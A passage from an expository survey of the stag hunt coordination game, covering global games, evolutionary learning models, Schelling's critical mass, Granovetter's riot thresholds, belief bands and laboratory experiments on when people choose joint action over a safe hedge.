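Morris and Shin work out how precise the forecast has to be. Let τ be the standard deviation of the forecast's error and σ that of each private reading, with both expressed as fractions of the 10 points that joint action pays. If the errors follow bell curves, players have only one reasonable strategy for every possible forecast when

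(σ² / τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²) / (σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π.

If the left-hand side is larger, some forecasts leave more than one equilibrium. When the forecast has a standard deviation of 2 points, private readings can have a standard deviation of at most about 1.3 points if the equilibrium is to be unique whatever the forecast. That limit falls to about 0.34 points when the forecast's standard deviation is 1, and to about 0.09 when it is 0.5. Each time the forecast's standard deviation halves, the limit for private readings falls to roughly a quarter of its previous size.

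This seriously limits the argument for the hedge. Two people looking at the same printed payoff table have no private readings of it, so both equilibria remain. Public information can also come from the players' own behaviour. Levin mentions work by Angeletos and Werning on currency crises, in which observing prices may restore common knowledge. Better private information may not lead to a unique outcome in such a market, because the price can make that information public. Hellwig has also studied the conditions for a unique outcome in a model of currency attacks.

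Even when the outcome is unique, public news can affect it far more than its accuracy would justify. Suppose the public forecast of h has a standard deviation of 1 and each private reading has a standard deviation of 0.3. Players then give their private reading about eleven times as much weight as the forecast when they estimate h. But if the forecast is 5.5, they join only if their estimate is below about 2.8, while a forecast of 4.5 raises that cut-off to about 7.2. A player who estimates h at 7 will therefore hedge if the forecast is 5.5 and join if it is 4.5, because the forecast is also evidence of what everyone else expects.

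Morris and Shin cite Michael Chwe's study of American television advertising as indirect evidence of this effect. Advertisers pay more per viewer during the Super Bowl, the American football final, than for smaller audiences. Chwe found that the companies that pay this premium tend to sell products whose buyers care what other people buy, such as computers and beer. Battery sellers have less reason to pay extra for viewers who know that many others are watching.

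Public information can also discourage joint action. With the same standard deviations, a forecast of 7 would lower the cut-off to about 1, so a widely publicised report that the hedge is attractive would deter even people who privately think it is worth only 2.

Players might also tell each other what they have seen. Morris and Shin report a result by Baliga and Morris on when such talk can be honest. Like Aumann's objection to promises, it depends on whether a hedger gains when the other player joins. If a hedger gains nothing, as in the running example, there is an equilibrium in which both players report their readings honestly and join whenever that is best for both. If a hedger gains, each player wants to talk the other into joining, and this fully honest equilibrium no longer exists. The case for expecting the hedge is therefore stronger when players cannot talk or have a motive to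 mislead each other.

### Other kinds of doubt

Players can fall slightly short of common knowledge in ways other than misreading a shared value of h. Jonathan Weinstein and Yildiz are associated with the more general objection that other small departures select other equilibria. If so, a theorist could obtain almost any prediction by choosing a suitable kind of doubt.

Yildiz's slides contain a worked example with a public forecast and private readings. He makes the errors in both as small as he likes while keeping them in a relation that preserves the forecast's effect on the cut-off. The cut-off can then fall anywhere between the two dominance regions, depending on the forecast. In one version, players facing a hedge worth 7 would join if the forecast had been below about 1.8.

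That version needs a strange forecast, one that is supposed to be almost exact but is wrong by more than 5 points. A player who sees 7 after such a forecast concludes that their own reading is probably too high and that the other player has seen something lower. Yildiz also considers players who are unsure how reliable the forecast is. After a large enough surprise, they stop using it to judge what the other has seen, and think the other's reading is about equally likely to be higher or lower than their own. In that case, players again choose a hedge worth 7. The example shows that small errors alone are not enough to select the hedge, but the version that selects joint action requires players to trust a forecast that has just been badly wrong.

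Van Damme and Carlsson raise a more practical difficulty themselves. Suppose everyone knows that the hedge is normally worth 7, but each player has a small, independent chance of an alternative worth more than 10. In Rousseau's story, this would be a hare that runs past only one hunter. Two players can still plan to join unless the better alternative appears, as long as each player's chance of getting it is no more than 30 per cent. Ten players who all need each other can do so only if the chance is below about 4 per cent. Doubt does not spread from player to player, because a player who is tempted learns nothing about whether the others are.

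Which model fits depends on what people are unsure about. If they are all estimating one quantity that affects everyone, such as the general return to acting alone, a global game is a reasonable model, and we should expect them to choose a hedge worth 7. If each is unsure about the others' private circumstances, joint action can survive, although it becomes fragile in large groups. Van Damme and Carlsson think the model has to be chosen case by case.

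### Habit and occasional mistakes

Hedging can also prevail among people who do no strategic reasoning. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) studied a finite population in which successful choices spread and people occasionally switch at random. These random switches, or mutations in biological terms, can also represent mistakes or experiments. Peyton Young published a related model the same year.

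In a simple version, everyone plays everyone else in each round and chooses whatever would have done best in the previous one. Joining is then the better choice if more than about 70 per cent of the others joined last time. Without mistakes, a population that starts out all hedging or all joining stays that way. A few mistakes make no lasting difference, because people return to the prevailing choice in the next round.

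Occasionally, though, enough people err at once to move the population from one state to the other. This takes mistakes by about 70 per cent of the population when everyone is hedging, but only about 30 per cent when everyone is joining. If everyone is equally prone to error and mistakes are rare, the population is far more likely to leave the all-join state, so over a very long time it hedges in almost all rounds. In any two-player stag hunt of this kind, the risk-dominant state is the harder one to leave.

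In a group of ten people who each err 1 per cent of the time, three simultaneous mistakes are enough to end joint action, which happens about once in 8,800 rounds. Ending the hedge takes eight simultaneous mistakes, because each joiner counts only the other people who join. That happens about once in 200 trillion rounds.

Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, question the assumption that people are equally prone to error in both states. If mistakes are experiments, people already getting the highest possible payoff have little reason to make them, while people stuck with a lower one may experiment to find something better. Bergin and Lipman prove that, with suitable error rates, any long-run outcome of the process without mistakes can persist when rare mistakes are added. The prediction therefore depends on an assumption about error rates that cannot be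 derived from the payoffs.

In the running example, where the hedge pays 7, joiners would have to be much more careful than hedgers to reverse the result. If hedgers err once in 100 choices, joiners would have to err less than about once in 46,000. If joiners always erred, say, ten times less often than hedgers, the prediction of hedging would still hold in the limit as mistakes became rarer. The objection shows that the hedge is not a mathematical necessity, but it is weaker in practice because it requires such a large gap in error rates. The required gap is smaller when the hedge pays only slightly more than 5.

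### How long the change takes

A population that starts with joint action may keep it for a very long time. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, studied how quickly such populations change and found that, in a large population where anyone may meet anyone, history largely determines what people do. With 100 people and the same 1 per cent error rate, 30 simultaneous mistakes would occur less than once in 10³⁴ rounds. The population would eventually drift to the hedge, but not within any realistic period.

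The wait can be much shorter when people deal only with their neighbours, and Ellison concluded that evolutionary forces may then determine the outcome. Suppose the 100 people stand in a circle and each plays only with the person on either side. A joiner with one hedging neighbour expects 5 from joining and 7 from hedging, and so switches to hedging. If two neighbours hedge by mistake in the same round, which happens roughly once in 100 rounds, hedging can spread around the whole circle in about 50 rounds. Two neighbours who join by mistake in a circle of hedgers don't start a similar spread, because each has a hedger on the other side and goes back to hedging.

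Interaction with neighbours favours the hedge only if people cannot move. *Local Conventions* models players who choose both where to live and what to do, and finds that only efficient choices survive when players revise both together. Joiners can gather in one place, earn 10 from each other and attract people from places where everyone hedges. Small neighbourhoods can make joint action vulnerable, but they can also protect it if joiners are free to leave partners who hedge.

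A few actors making a single decision differ from these populations because they have no earlier rounds to imitate and no long run in which rare mistakes can accumulate. The case for expecting them to hedge therefore rests mainly on the global-game argument. That argument is strongest when each actor privately estimates the value of the same hedge, when the actors have little reliable information in common, and when the joint action needs nearly everyone to take part. Laboratory experiments, discussed later, test how closely people follow its predictions.

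## The case that expectations and history decide: thresholds and bands

Two groups of a hundred people may face the same payoffs, even though everyone in one group has always joined and everyone in the other has always hedged. As long as mistakes are rare, both groups are likely to carry on as before. The payoffs explain why each group is stable, but explaining why one joins and the other hedges requires knowing how each group started.

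Several theorists argue that expectations and history normally decide the outcome. Payoff dominance and risk dominance describe the payoffs, but people act on what they expect of each other, and they form those expectations largely from what others have already done. Groups with the same payoffs can therefore reach different outcomes if they started differently or if different people moved first.

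### Conventions and starting points

In *Convention*, Lewis (1969) developed a philosophical account of this kind from a suggestion of Hume's, using the ideas of coordination problems and common knowledge. On his account, a convention is a regularity in behaviour that solves a coordination problem within a group. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes this as arguably still the received view. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to, and every uneventful journey confirms the expectation, but keeping right would have worked just as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes conventions as "up to us" because neither human nature nor the rest of the world settles them.

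Hedging can sustain itself in the same way, but unlike with a rule of the road, everyone would prefer the alternative. Lewis's account explains why a practice lasts once people expect it, but not which practice they will come to expect.

One way to fill that gap is to follow a population over time. Suppose people meet at random and successful choices gradually spread. In the running example, the share of joiners grows if it starts above 70 per cent and shrinks if it starts below, so the critical belief is also the starting share that determines whether the population moves towards joining or hedging. Skyrms concludes that a population of hedgers cannot reach joint action this way, because the first few joiners do worse than everyone around them and give up. He finds the same result for a large class of similar processes.

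The dividing line depends on how people learn and is not always at 70 per cent, so predicting anything from a group's history also requires knowing how its members learn. Hauert and Miękisz consider people who compare their results with someone they have just played against. When a joiner and a hedger do this, the joiner has always earned nothing from their encounter, while the hedger has earned 7. The dividing line rises to about 78 per cent if each person has ten partners and to 93 per cent with four. With three, joint action disappears from any population that contains a hedger. *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt* makes the general point that, in extreme cases, the range of starting points that leads to an outcome can be arbitrarily small under one learning rule and arbitrarily large under another.

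In Skyrms's work with Robin Pemantle, people learn whom to meet as well as what to do. They become more likely to return to partners with whom they did well. Joiners soon find each other, and hedgers end up meeting other hedgers even though they do not care whom they meet. If people occasionally copy whoever is doing best, and change partners much faster than they change strategies, joint action spreads to everyone. If they instead choose the best reply to their last partner, the population splits into joiners and hedgers who never meet. If people change partners and strategies at more similar speeds, a small group may end up all joining or all hedging, depending partly on early chance events.

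### Critical mass

*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) begins with professional ice hockey players, most of whom did not wear helmets even after one of them suffered a terrible head injury. One player told *Newsweek* that playing without one was foolish, that he did it because the others did, and that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear a helmet.

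Schelling plots the payoff from each of two choices against the number of people who make one of them. If each choice is better when enough others make it, there are two stable outcomes, and people can get stuck in the worse one, with "everyone waiting for the others to switch". If people choose once and for all, he argues, communication may be enough to get them out without a rule, because nobody has a reason to hold back once they all expect each other to make the better choice.

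*Notes for a history of the critical mass model* describes the possibility of several static equilibria as Schelling's main finding in his work on such models. Schelling also asks how large a group must be to leave the worse equilibrium. Suppose joining pays 10 times the share of others who join, while hedging pays 3 plus 4 times that share, because hedgers also benefit from other people's efforts. If everyone hedges, they each get 3. Once about 30 per cent join, the joiners get at least that much, so their coalition is worth forming. At 40 per cent, a joiner gets 4 and a hedger 4.6, so joiners are better off than if everyone hedged, but each would gain by switching to hedging. Only past 50 per cent does joining pay more than hedging, which gives the remaining hedgers a reason to join without any agreement. In the running example, where hedging always pays 7, the coalition becomes worth forming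 at the same size at which joining starts to pay more than hedging.

The size of the population can also determine which game people are playing. Suppose joining pays 0.1 for each other person who joins, and hedging pays 3 plus 0.04 for each other person who joins. Joining is then better only if more than 50 others join, so in a population of 41, hedging is always better for the individual. But each person gets 4 if everyone joins and only 3 if everyone hedges, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Schelling describes the many-person prisoner's dilemma as a game that would have two equilibria if there were enough people to get "over the hump".

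Avramopoulos (2016), in *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt*, applies the idea of two stable outcomes to internet security. The protocol that directs traffic between networks is vulnerable to attacks and mistakes. A network that adopts a secure version alone bears the cost and gets no extra security, but the benefits rise quickly as others adopt it. Avramopoulos treats this as a stag hunt with many players and considers its outcome notoriously hard to predict. The slow adoption he describes fits a stag hunt, but it would also fit a prisoner's dilemma or a secure version that was not worth its cost.

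He therefore looks for ways to change the players' situation, such as an election combined with some means of enforcing voluntary commitments, or an outside insurer who compensates anyone who joins in vain. In the running example, an insurer could promise to raise a disappointed joiner's payoff from 0 to slightly more than 7. Joining would then be better whatever the others did, so everyone would join and the insurer would pay nothing. But the players must believe that the insurer could pay if the others stayed out.

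### Who moves first

In the original two-player game, both players choose at the same time. Suppose instead that one player moves first, publicly and irreversibly. If she joins, the other player must choose between 10 and 7, so he will join too. She still needs to be 70 per cent sure that he will join, but that now depends only on whether he notices her move and prefers 10 to 7. This is much easier to be sure of than what he would do without seeing her choice.

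In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) studies groups whose members act one after another and differ in how readily they join. A person's *adoption threshold* is the number or share of others who must act before that person will. Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. One person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and the process continues until all 100 are rioting.

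If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the average threshold rises from 49.5 to 49.51. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends with one participant. Granovetter suggests that newspapers would describe the original crowd as radicals and the new one as a lone troublemaker among solid citizens. The two crowds are almost identical, so it is risky to infer what people want from what a group does.

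| People already rioting | Original crowd: people willing to riot | Changed crowd: people willing to riot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |

The changed crowd stops at the second row, where the number willing to riot is no higher than the number already rioting. In general, if F(r) is the share of people whose threshold is r or less, and a share r is rioting now, the share rioting in the next period is F(r). The process stops when F(r) = r. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, state the condition for a complete cascade, which is that at every level of participation short of the whole group, the number of people with thresholds at or below that level must exceed it.

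This sensitivity also appears when thresholds follow a bell curve, which is less artificial than an even spread. Granovetter considers such a crowd of 100 people, with an average threshold of 25. As the standard deviation increases, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. At that point, the crowd has just enough people with low thresholds to keep the riot growing.

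Chance can have the same effect. If crowds of 100 form at random from a large city whose residents' thresholds are evenly spread, 37 per cent of them will contain nobody with threshold 0. Another 14 per cent will contain one person with threshold 0 but nobody with threshold 1. About half of the crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, although everyone would riot in a crowd that matched the city's even spread exactly. The original crowd also usually ends with a single rioter if people give their friends' behaviour more weight than that of strangers.

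Macy and Evtushenko find that group outcomes become more predictable when individual choices become slightly less predictable. In their version of Granovetter's model, a person's chance of joining rises smoothly as participation approaches and passes their threshold, and people can leave again. With errors in about 3 per cent of choices on average, much of the original model's unpredictability disappears. People make most of these errors close to their thresholds, which is where cascades stall. Someone with a threshold of 2 who sees one rioter will join about 45 per cent of the time, so it no longer matters much if nobody has a threshold of 1.

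This kind of randomness helps only if some people are nearly willing to start. If everyone had a threshold of 70, as in a large group playing the running example, a person's chance of joining when nobody else had would be less than one in a million. Differences between people can therefore help start a joint action. Suppose each person who joins gets 0.1 for every other person who joins, and people's hedges range in equal steps from just under 0 to just under 9.9. Their thresholds then run from 0 to 99, as in Granovetter's original crowd, and the people with the worst hedges join first.

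The people in Granovetter's model respond to what others have already done and do not look ahead. In the changed crowd, a person with threshold 2 who did look ahead, and who knew the others' thresholds, could see that becoming the second rioter would bring out everyone else. If that person would be better off in a full riot, waiting would be a mistake. The model therefore suits large crowds of strangers better than a few well-informed actors who study each other's intentions.

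Who changes strategy first can matter more than how many do. Skyrms imagines a group in which everyone deals with one central figure, the Huntsman, who changes his strategy much less often than the others. The others choose the best reply to their partners' last move. If everyone is hedging and the Huntsman joins, everyone will probably be joining two rounds later. If everyone is joining and he hedges, the group is equally likely to switch to hedging. In the long run, the group spends about half its time in each state. An influential actor can therefore counteract the drift towards hedging if the others follow and the actor does not quickly change course.

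### Five actors

Suppose five actors face the payoffs of the running example, so the hedge yields 7 and joining yields 10 if enough of the other four join and 0 otherwise. An actor should still join only if the chance of success is above 70 per cent, but that chance now depends on several people. Assume each of the others joins independently with probability q. If all four must join, the chance of success is q⁴, which reaches 0.7 when q is about 0.915. If at least three must join, the chance is q⁴ + 4q³(1 − q), which reaches 0.7 when q is about 0.73.

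| Other joiners needed, out of four | Confidence needed in each |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.915 |
| 3 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.26 |

Allowing one absentee lowers the required confidence almost to the two-player level. If everyone must take part, the required confidence rises with the size of the group. Hume thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow but that a thousand people could not. In the running example, if all thousand had to take part, each of the others would need to be about 99.96 per cent reliable.

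These figures assume that the others choose independently. If the other four would all join or all hedge together, perhaps because they follow the same adviser, a confidence of 0.7 is enough however many of them must join. If they are equally likely to choose together or separately, the confidence needed when all four must join is about 0.86. Choosing together makes it easier to justify joining a project that needs everyone and harder to justify joining one that needs only one or two others.

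Everyone joining and everyone hedging are both stable whether the project needs all five actors or any four, but only the project that needs four can survive a single departure. If all five are needed, one absentee reduces the others' payoff from 10 to 0, and they will turn to the hedge. The others still get 10 if four are enough, and the absentee, who is getting 7, would do better to return.

When actors move in turn, publicly and irreversibly, all but the first need less trust in the others than when everyone chooses at once. Suppose all five are needed. The first mover must still believe that each of the other four will join with a probability of at least about 0.915. The second has seen one actor join, and needs a probability of only 0.89 for each of the remaining three. The threshold falls to 0.84 for the third mover and 0.7 for the fourth, and the fifth can join without risk.

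### When a partial option is best

So far, each actor has had a single cut-off between hedging and joining. In some situations, a *band* replaces the cut-off. This is a range in which a partial option is best, past choices persist, the actor's belief does not determine the choice, or more than one outcome is stable. "Band" here covers results from separate literatures that no common theory connects, and evidence for one kind of band is not evidence for another.

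Suppose one player in the two-player game can cooperate partially. One partial option yields 9 if the other player joins, which happens with probability p, and 5 otherwise, for an average of 5 + 4p. A worse one yields 7 and 4 in the same cases, for an average of 4 + 3p.

| Probability that the other joins | Hedge | Join | Partial option, 5 + 4p | Partial option, 4 + 3p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 7 | 4 | 6.6 | 5.2 |
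| 0.6 | 7 | 6 | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 7.5 | 8 | 6.25 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 8.6 | 6.7 |

The option paying 5 + 4p is better than the hedge when p is above 0.5 and better than joining when p is below about 0.83, so it is the best choice between those values. The option paying 4 + 3p is never best. At the old critical belief of 0.7, hedging and joining both pay 7, so a partial option of this kind has a band of beliefs where it is best only if it pays more than 7 there. The first option pays 7.8 at that belief, and the second pays 6.1.

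Even the better partial option, which makes sense for one uncertain actor, is not stable once everyone chooses it, because each player would gain by switching. If the option does not count as joining, it does nothing for the other player, and when both take it each gets 5 but could get 7 by hedging. If it does count, each gets 9 but could get 10 by joining fully.

Adding the partial option can still destroy joint action or help a group reach it, depending on whether the option helps the people who join fully. Suppose 75 per cent of a large population joined last time, and everyone now chooses what would have paid most in that round. Without the partial option, they all join, because joining pays 7.5 and hedging pays 7. With it, they all take the partial option, because it pays 8. If partial action does not count as joining, everyone hedges in the next round, because nobody joined in this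 one. If it does count, everyone moves on to full joint action, and would have done so even from a starting share of 60 per cent.

### When past choices persist

Suppose switching in either direction lowers an actor's payoff by 1. A hedger should then join only if 10p − 1 is greater than 7, so p must be above 0.8. A joiner should leave only if 7 − 1 is greater than 10p, so p must be below 0.6. When p is between 0.6 and 0.8, actors do best to continue as they are.

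An actor who starts out hedging and becomes more confident that others will cooperate will still hedge at 0.75 but join at 0.85. If confidence then falls back to 0.75, the actor will keep joining. So two actors with identical payoffs and beliefs can make opposite choices because one of them joined earlier.

A group can also stay divided within the band. If 65 per cent of a large population join, joiners get 6.5 and hedgers 7, but the difference is too small to justify switching. Without a switching cost, that population would drift towards hedging.

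The band narrows as the choice lasts longer. If actors expect to stay with a choice for ten rounds at the same level of confidence, a one-time cost of 1 averages 0.1 a round, and the band shrinks to between 0.69 and 0.71. If instead joining costs 2 and leaving is free, the band for a single round runs from 0.7 to 0.9.

Schelling mentions such *turnaround costs* in passing and adds that they make it important to guess what will happen next. Someone who joins a coalition that never reaches critical mass incurs these costs, and someone who leaves too early may incur them to rejoin. He leaves them out of his main analysis, so the figures here illustrate his remark and do not come from a model of his.

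### When beliefs are imprecise

Suppose an actor can say only that p, the probability that the others cooperate, lies between 0.6 and 0.8. Joining is then worth between 6 and 8 on average, and the hedge is worth 7. The choice depends on the actor's rule for dealing with this imprecision. A cautious actor who judges each option by its lowest average payoff will hedge. One who looks at the highest will join, and one who takes the midpoint will be indifferent. An actor who requires one option to be better at every probability in the range will find that neither is.

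With five actors, such a range can appear even if one actor is sure of each other actor's probability of joining. Suppose that probability is exactly 0.9 for each of the other four and all four are needed, but the actor does not know how their choices are related. The chance that all four join could then be anything from 0.6 to 0.9. A cautious actor would hedge, and would join only if each probability were at least 0.925.

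Ui (2024), in *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games*, shows how caution of this kind can spread through a group. In his opening example, a very large number of players decide whether to invest in a project. Investing pays 2 if the project succeeds and loses 1 if it fails, while staying out pays 0. The project succeeds only if more than two-thirds of the players invest and conditions are good, which has a probability of one half. If the players know nothing more, it is stable for everyone to invest, because investing then pays 0.5 on average, and it is also stable for nobody to invest.

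Each player then receives a private tip about the conditions. The tips are right with a probability between 50 and 100 per cent, but nobody knows how accurate they are. A cautious player who is told that conditions are bad stays out, fearing that the tip is reliable. A cautious player who is told that they are good also stays out, fearing that the tips are worthless, because then half of the others will have been told that conditions are bad and stayed out, and the project will fail. So nobody invests. If everyone had known that the tips were worthless, they could have ignored them, and both equilibria would have remained.

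Ui's wider result is that information of uncertain quality makes more players choose the option with a fixed payoff. Information that everyone knows to be poor instead favours whichever option would be better, before any private news arrives, if every share of joiners were equally likely. When that option is joint action, information known to be poor encourages joining, while information of uncertain quality discourages it.

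Whether this caution is harmful depends on which option is safe. News of uncertain quality makes a currency crisis less likely, because speculators are safe if they don't attack, but it makes a debt crisis more likely, because creditors are safe if they refuse to renew a loan. Both predictions assume that players judge each option by its worst case. People who act on a single best estimate would have no such band.

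### When two outcomes are stable

The remaining kind of band is a range of conditions rather than beliefs. In the original two-player game, it covers hedges worth between 0 and 10, unless private errors reduce it to a single point, the global-game cut-off of 5.

Within the range, the outcome depends on how conditions got there. Suppose everyone is joining while the hedge pays 2, and its value slowly rises to 9. Nobody gains by being the only one to leave, so joint action can continue. Now suppose the hedge used to pay 11, so that everyone chose it, and its value falls to 3. Hedging can continue even though joint action pays more than three times as much, because a person who joins alone gains nothing. In both cases, people stay put because of what everyone else is doing, not because of switching costs.

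Granovetter's crowd with an average threshold of 25 also has a band of this sort. When the standard deviation of the thresholds is below about 12.2, participation can settle either at a low level or near 100. If the standard deviation is 10, a riot that starts from nothing will stop at about one person, but if something else first brings 15 people out, nearly everyone will follow. Some models of races between AI developers also have ranges with more than one stable outcome.

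A temporary measure can have a lasting effect in such a range. An insurer could guarantee joiners slightly more than 7 and withdraw the guarantee once everyone had joined, because each would be getting 10 and would lose by leaving. Outside the range, participation would fall back as soon as the support ended.

### When a single threshold is enough

A simple threshold is enough for many purposes. It gives the right choice for an actor who has only two options, can change course easily and has a fairly precise belief about what the others will do. Actors can have very different thresholds, as in Granovetter's crowd, without any of them needing a band. In each case below, a threshold of 0.7 would imply that the actor joins.

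| Situation | Choice that the band leads to |
|---|---|
| The belief is 0.75 and a partial option pays 5 + 4p | Take the partial option |
| The belief is 0.75, the actor is hedging, and switching costs 1 | Go on hedging |
| The belief lies between 0.65 and 0.85 and the actor is cautious | Hedge |

Coexistence is consistent with each actor having a threshold. Someone who expects everyone else to hedge puts the probability that others will join near 0, and so hedges, as the threshold implies. But coexistence rules out a single cut-off in outside conditions, such as a value of the hedge above which groups always hedge and below which they always join.

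Apart from these bands, a threshold can also fail because too many joiners can put a person off. Granovetter's model assumes that once enough others have joined for a person to want to join, that person will still want to as more people join. But he gives the example of a restaurant in an unfamiliar town, which puts people off both when it is nearly empty and when it is so full that the wait would be too long. Similarly, a cautious person might join a riot when half the crowd has joined and leave when 90 per cent have, for fear of a harsh official response. A group with many such people may swing between high and low participation without settling.

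An actor who hedges even though their best estimate of p is 0.75 may therefore be avoiding a switching cost or guarding against an imprecise belief. Covering the switching cost would persuade the actor only in the first case. In the second, the actor would need better information that narrowed the range for p to between 0.72 and 0.78.

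## What people choose in experiments

The three views predict different choices when strangers play a stag hunt for money. If people choose by payoff dominance, nearly everyone should join, however good the hedge is. If they choose by risk dominance, two players should join when the critical belief is below one half and hedge when it is above. If their choices depend on expectations and history, groups with the same payoffs should settle on different outcomes, depending on how their first rounds went.

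Laboratory experiments suit this comparison because the experimenter sets the payoffs and so knows the critical belief. The players, mostly students, choose at computers without knowing who their partners are.

### Near copies of the running example

*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) pooled eight earlier experiments in which 970 people played two-player stag hunts. Players could not talk beforehand, and their partners changed between rounds. In some of these games the hedge paid the same whatever the partner did, as in the running example. The table rescales those games so that joint action pays 10 and joining alone pays 0.

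| Hedge pays | Critical belief | Participants | Joined in round 1 | Joined in round 8 | Lowest and highest session, round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 0.33 | 10 | 90% | 100% | Only one session |
| 5 | 0.5 | 90 | 69% | 90% | 70% and 100% |
| 6.9 | 0.69 | 90 | 73% | 53% | 36% and 69% |
| 7.5 | 0.75 | 110 | 60% | 56% | 0% and 100% |
| 8 | 0.8 | 80 | 41% | 13% | 0% and 50% |

Payoff dominance does not easily explain the bottom row. Joint action was still the best outcome for both players, but by the eighth round only about one person in eight joined. Risk dominance predicts poorly at the start, when clear majorities of people with hedges worth 6.9 and 7.5 joined. Even after eight rounds, about half of the people with these hedges were still joining.

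A simple learning model, in which people choose whatever would have paid most in the previous round, does better. In this model, joint action should spread when the share of joiners starts above the critical belief and shrink when it starts below. The averages moved in the predicted direction in every row except the one for a hedge worth 6.9, where the first-round share of 73 per cent was only just above the critical belief.

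When the hedge was worth 7.5, everyone joined in at least one session, and nobody did in another. We would expect this spread under the third view, but the sessions came from three experiments with different procedures, which may explain some of it. For instance, among games with a critical belief of 0.8, Dal Bó and colleagues found more joint action in experiments where the same two people could expect to meet more often.

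Across eight experiments, the critical belief had no clear effect on first-round choices once the analysis controlled for which option was risk-dominant. By the eighth round, joint action was roughly 18 percentage points more common when the critical belief was ten points lower. People seem to respond to the critical belief mainly through experience. They start out fairly hopeful that others will join, and the payoffs determine how badly they do if they join and others don't.

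### Sixteen games on one screen

Most earlier experiments used games with critical beliefs between about 0.67 and 0.8. To cover a wider range, Dal Bó and colleagues had 70 Brown University students play sixteen stag hunts at once, for fifteen rounds, with a new partner each round. In every game, each player earned 90 points if both joined and 60 if both hedged. The games differed in what each player earned when one joined and the other hedged. Eight of the sixteen games follow.

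| Lone joiner gets | Hedger facing a joiner gets | Critical belief | Joined in round 1 | Joined in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 | 0.24 | 84% | 97% |
| 30 | 45 | 0.40 | 74% | 80% |
| 10 | 25 | 0.43 | 63% | 57% |
| 20 | 45 | 0.47 | 59% | 40% |
| 30 | 65 | 0.55 | 56% | 36% |
| 20 | 65 | 0.62 | 47% | 20% |
| 40 | 85 | 0.80 | 60% | 50% |
| 10 | 85 | 0.91 | 40% | 9% |

Joint action generally becomes less common as the critical belief rises, but it doesn't drop suddenly at one half. In the last round, only 40 per cent of students chose joint action in the game with a critical belief of 0.47, where it was risk-dominant, while half chose it in the game with a critical belief of 0.8, where hedging was risk-dominant. A lone joiner gets 40 points in the second game, instead of the 60 from mutual hedging, but only 20 in the first. The students may have paid more attention to the lone joiner's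 loss than we would expect from the critical belief alone.

Groups also diverged in the game with a critical belief of 0.43, where joint action rose above 90 per cent in one session and fell below 20 per cent in another. All the students came from the same university and followed the same procedure, so this difference between sessions is better evidence for the third view than the spread in the pooled data.

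The setting also made a large difference. Another 68 students played only the game with a critical belief of 0.62, once per round. Joint action became more common with experience and reached high levels, whereas it had fallen to 20 per cent among the students who played that game alongside fifteen other games. A separate analysis of the sixteen-game screens found that people joined more often in the first round when the neighbouring games on the screen favoured joining.

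Dal Bó and colleagues also tested whether complexity was responsible by adding three intermediate options between joining and hedging to single games. The results hardly changed, and only a minority of participants chose an intermediate option. This is little evidence about the range of beliefs in which a partial option is best. Against a partner who fully joined or fully hedged, the intermediate payoffs lay almost exactly on a straight line between the payoffs from joining and hedging, so a partial option had no appreciable advantage over the better of the two. It could pay clearly more than both only if the partner also chose a partial option.

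Dislike of gambling does not seem to explain the hedging. In a parallel treatment with 70 students, points were converted into percentage chances of winning 35 dollars instead of directly into money. A player who wants the best chance of the prize should then maximise average points, however much he or she dislikes risk. By the last round, the two treatments did not differ significantly in any of the sixteen games.

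### The cost of a wrong choice

Two games can have the same critical belief even if a mistake costs much more in one than in the other. Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck (2001) compared three such games in *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*. Sixty-four people played each game, in groups of eight, for 75 rounds. In all three games, each player earned 45 if both joined, a player who joined alone earned 0, and the critical belief was 0.8.

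| Hedger facing a joiner gets | Mutual hedging pays each | Cost of joining at a fifty-fifty belief | Joined in round 1 | Joined in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 40 | 15 | 53% | 31% |
| 40 | 20 | 7.5 | 70% | 55% |
| 42 | 12 | 4.5 | 75% | 71% |

The percentages come from the pooled data of Dal Bó and colleagues, and the last row includes another 64 people who played an equivalent game in a different experiment. When a wrong choice reduced payoffs more, people joined less at the start and moved towards the hedge faster. A theory based only on the critical belief would predict the same behaviour in all three games.

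Two other differences between the rows complicate this comparison. Mutual joint action paid 5 points more than mutual hedging in the top row and 33 more in the bottom row, so the people whose mistakes lost them the most points also had the least to gain from coordinating. The hedge's payoff also varied less in the top row, by 5 points compared with 30 in the bottom row.

*Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* tried to separate these influences in three games with 192 participants. The critical belief was again 0.8 in all three. Two of the games differed only in the scale of their payoffs, so a mistake cost more in one, but the relative riskiness of the options was the same. The higher cost had no effect on how often people joined. But they hedged much more when the hedge's payoff varied less relative to the payoff from joint action. If this generalises,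 a hedge with a fixed payoff, like the one in the running example, should be particularly attractive.

In both experiments, a higher cost for mistakes still made people more likely to choose the best response and more sensitive to what had happened in earlier rounds. A group with a lot at stake may therefore settle faster, but on whichever outcome its early rounds favoured.

### Large groups and fixed pairs

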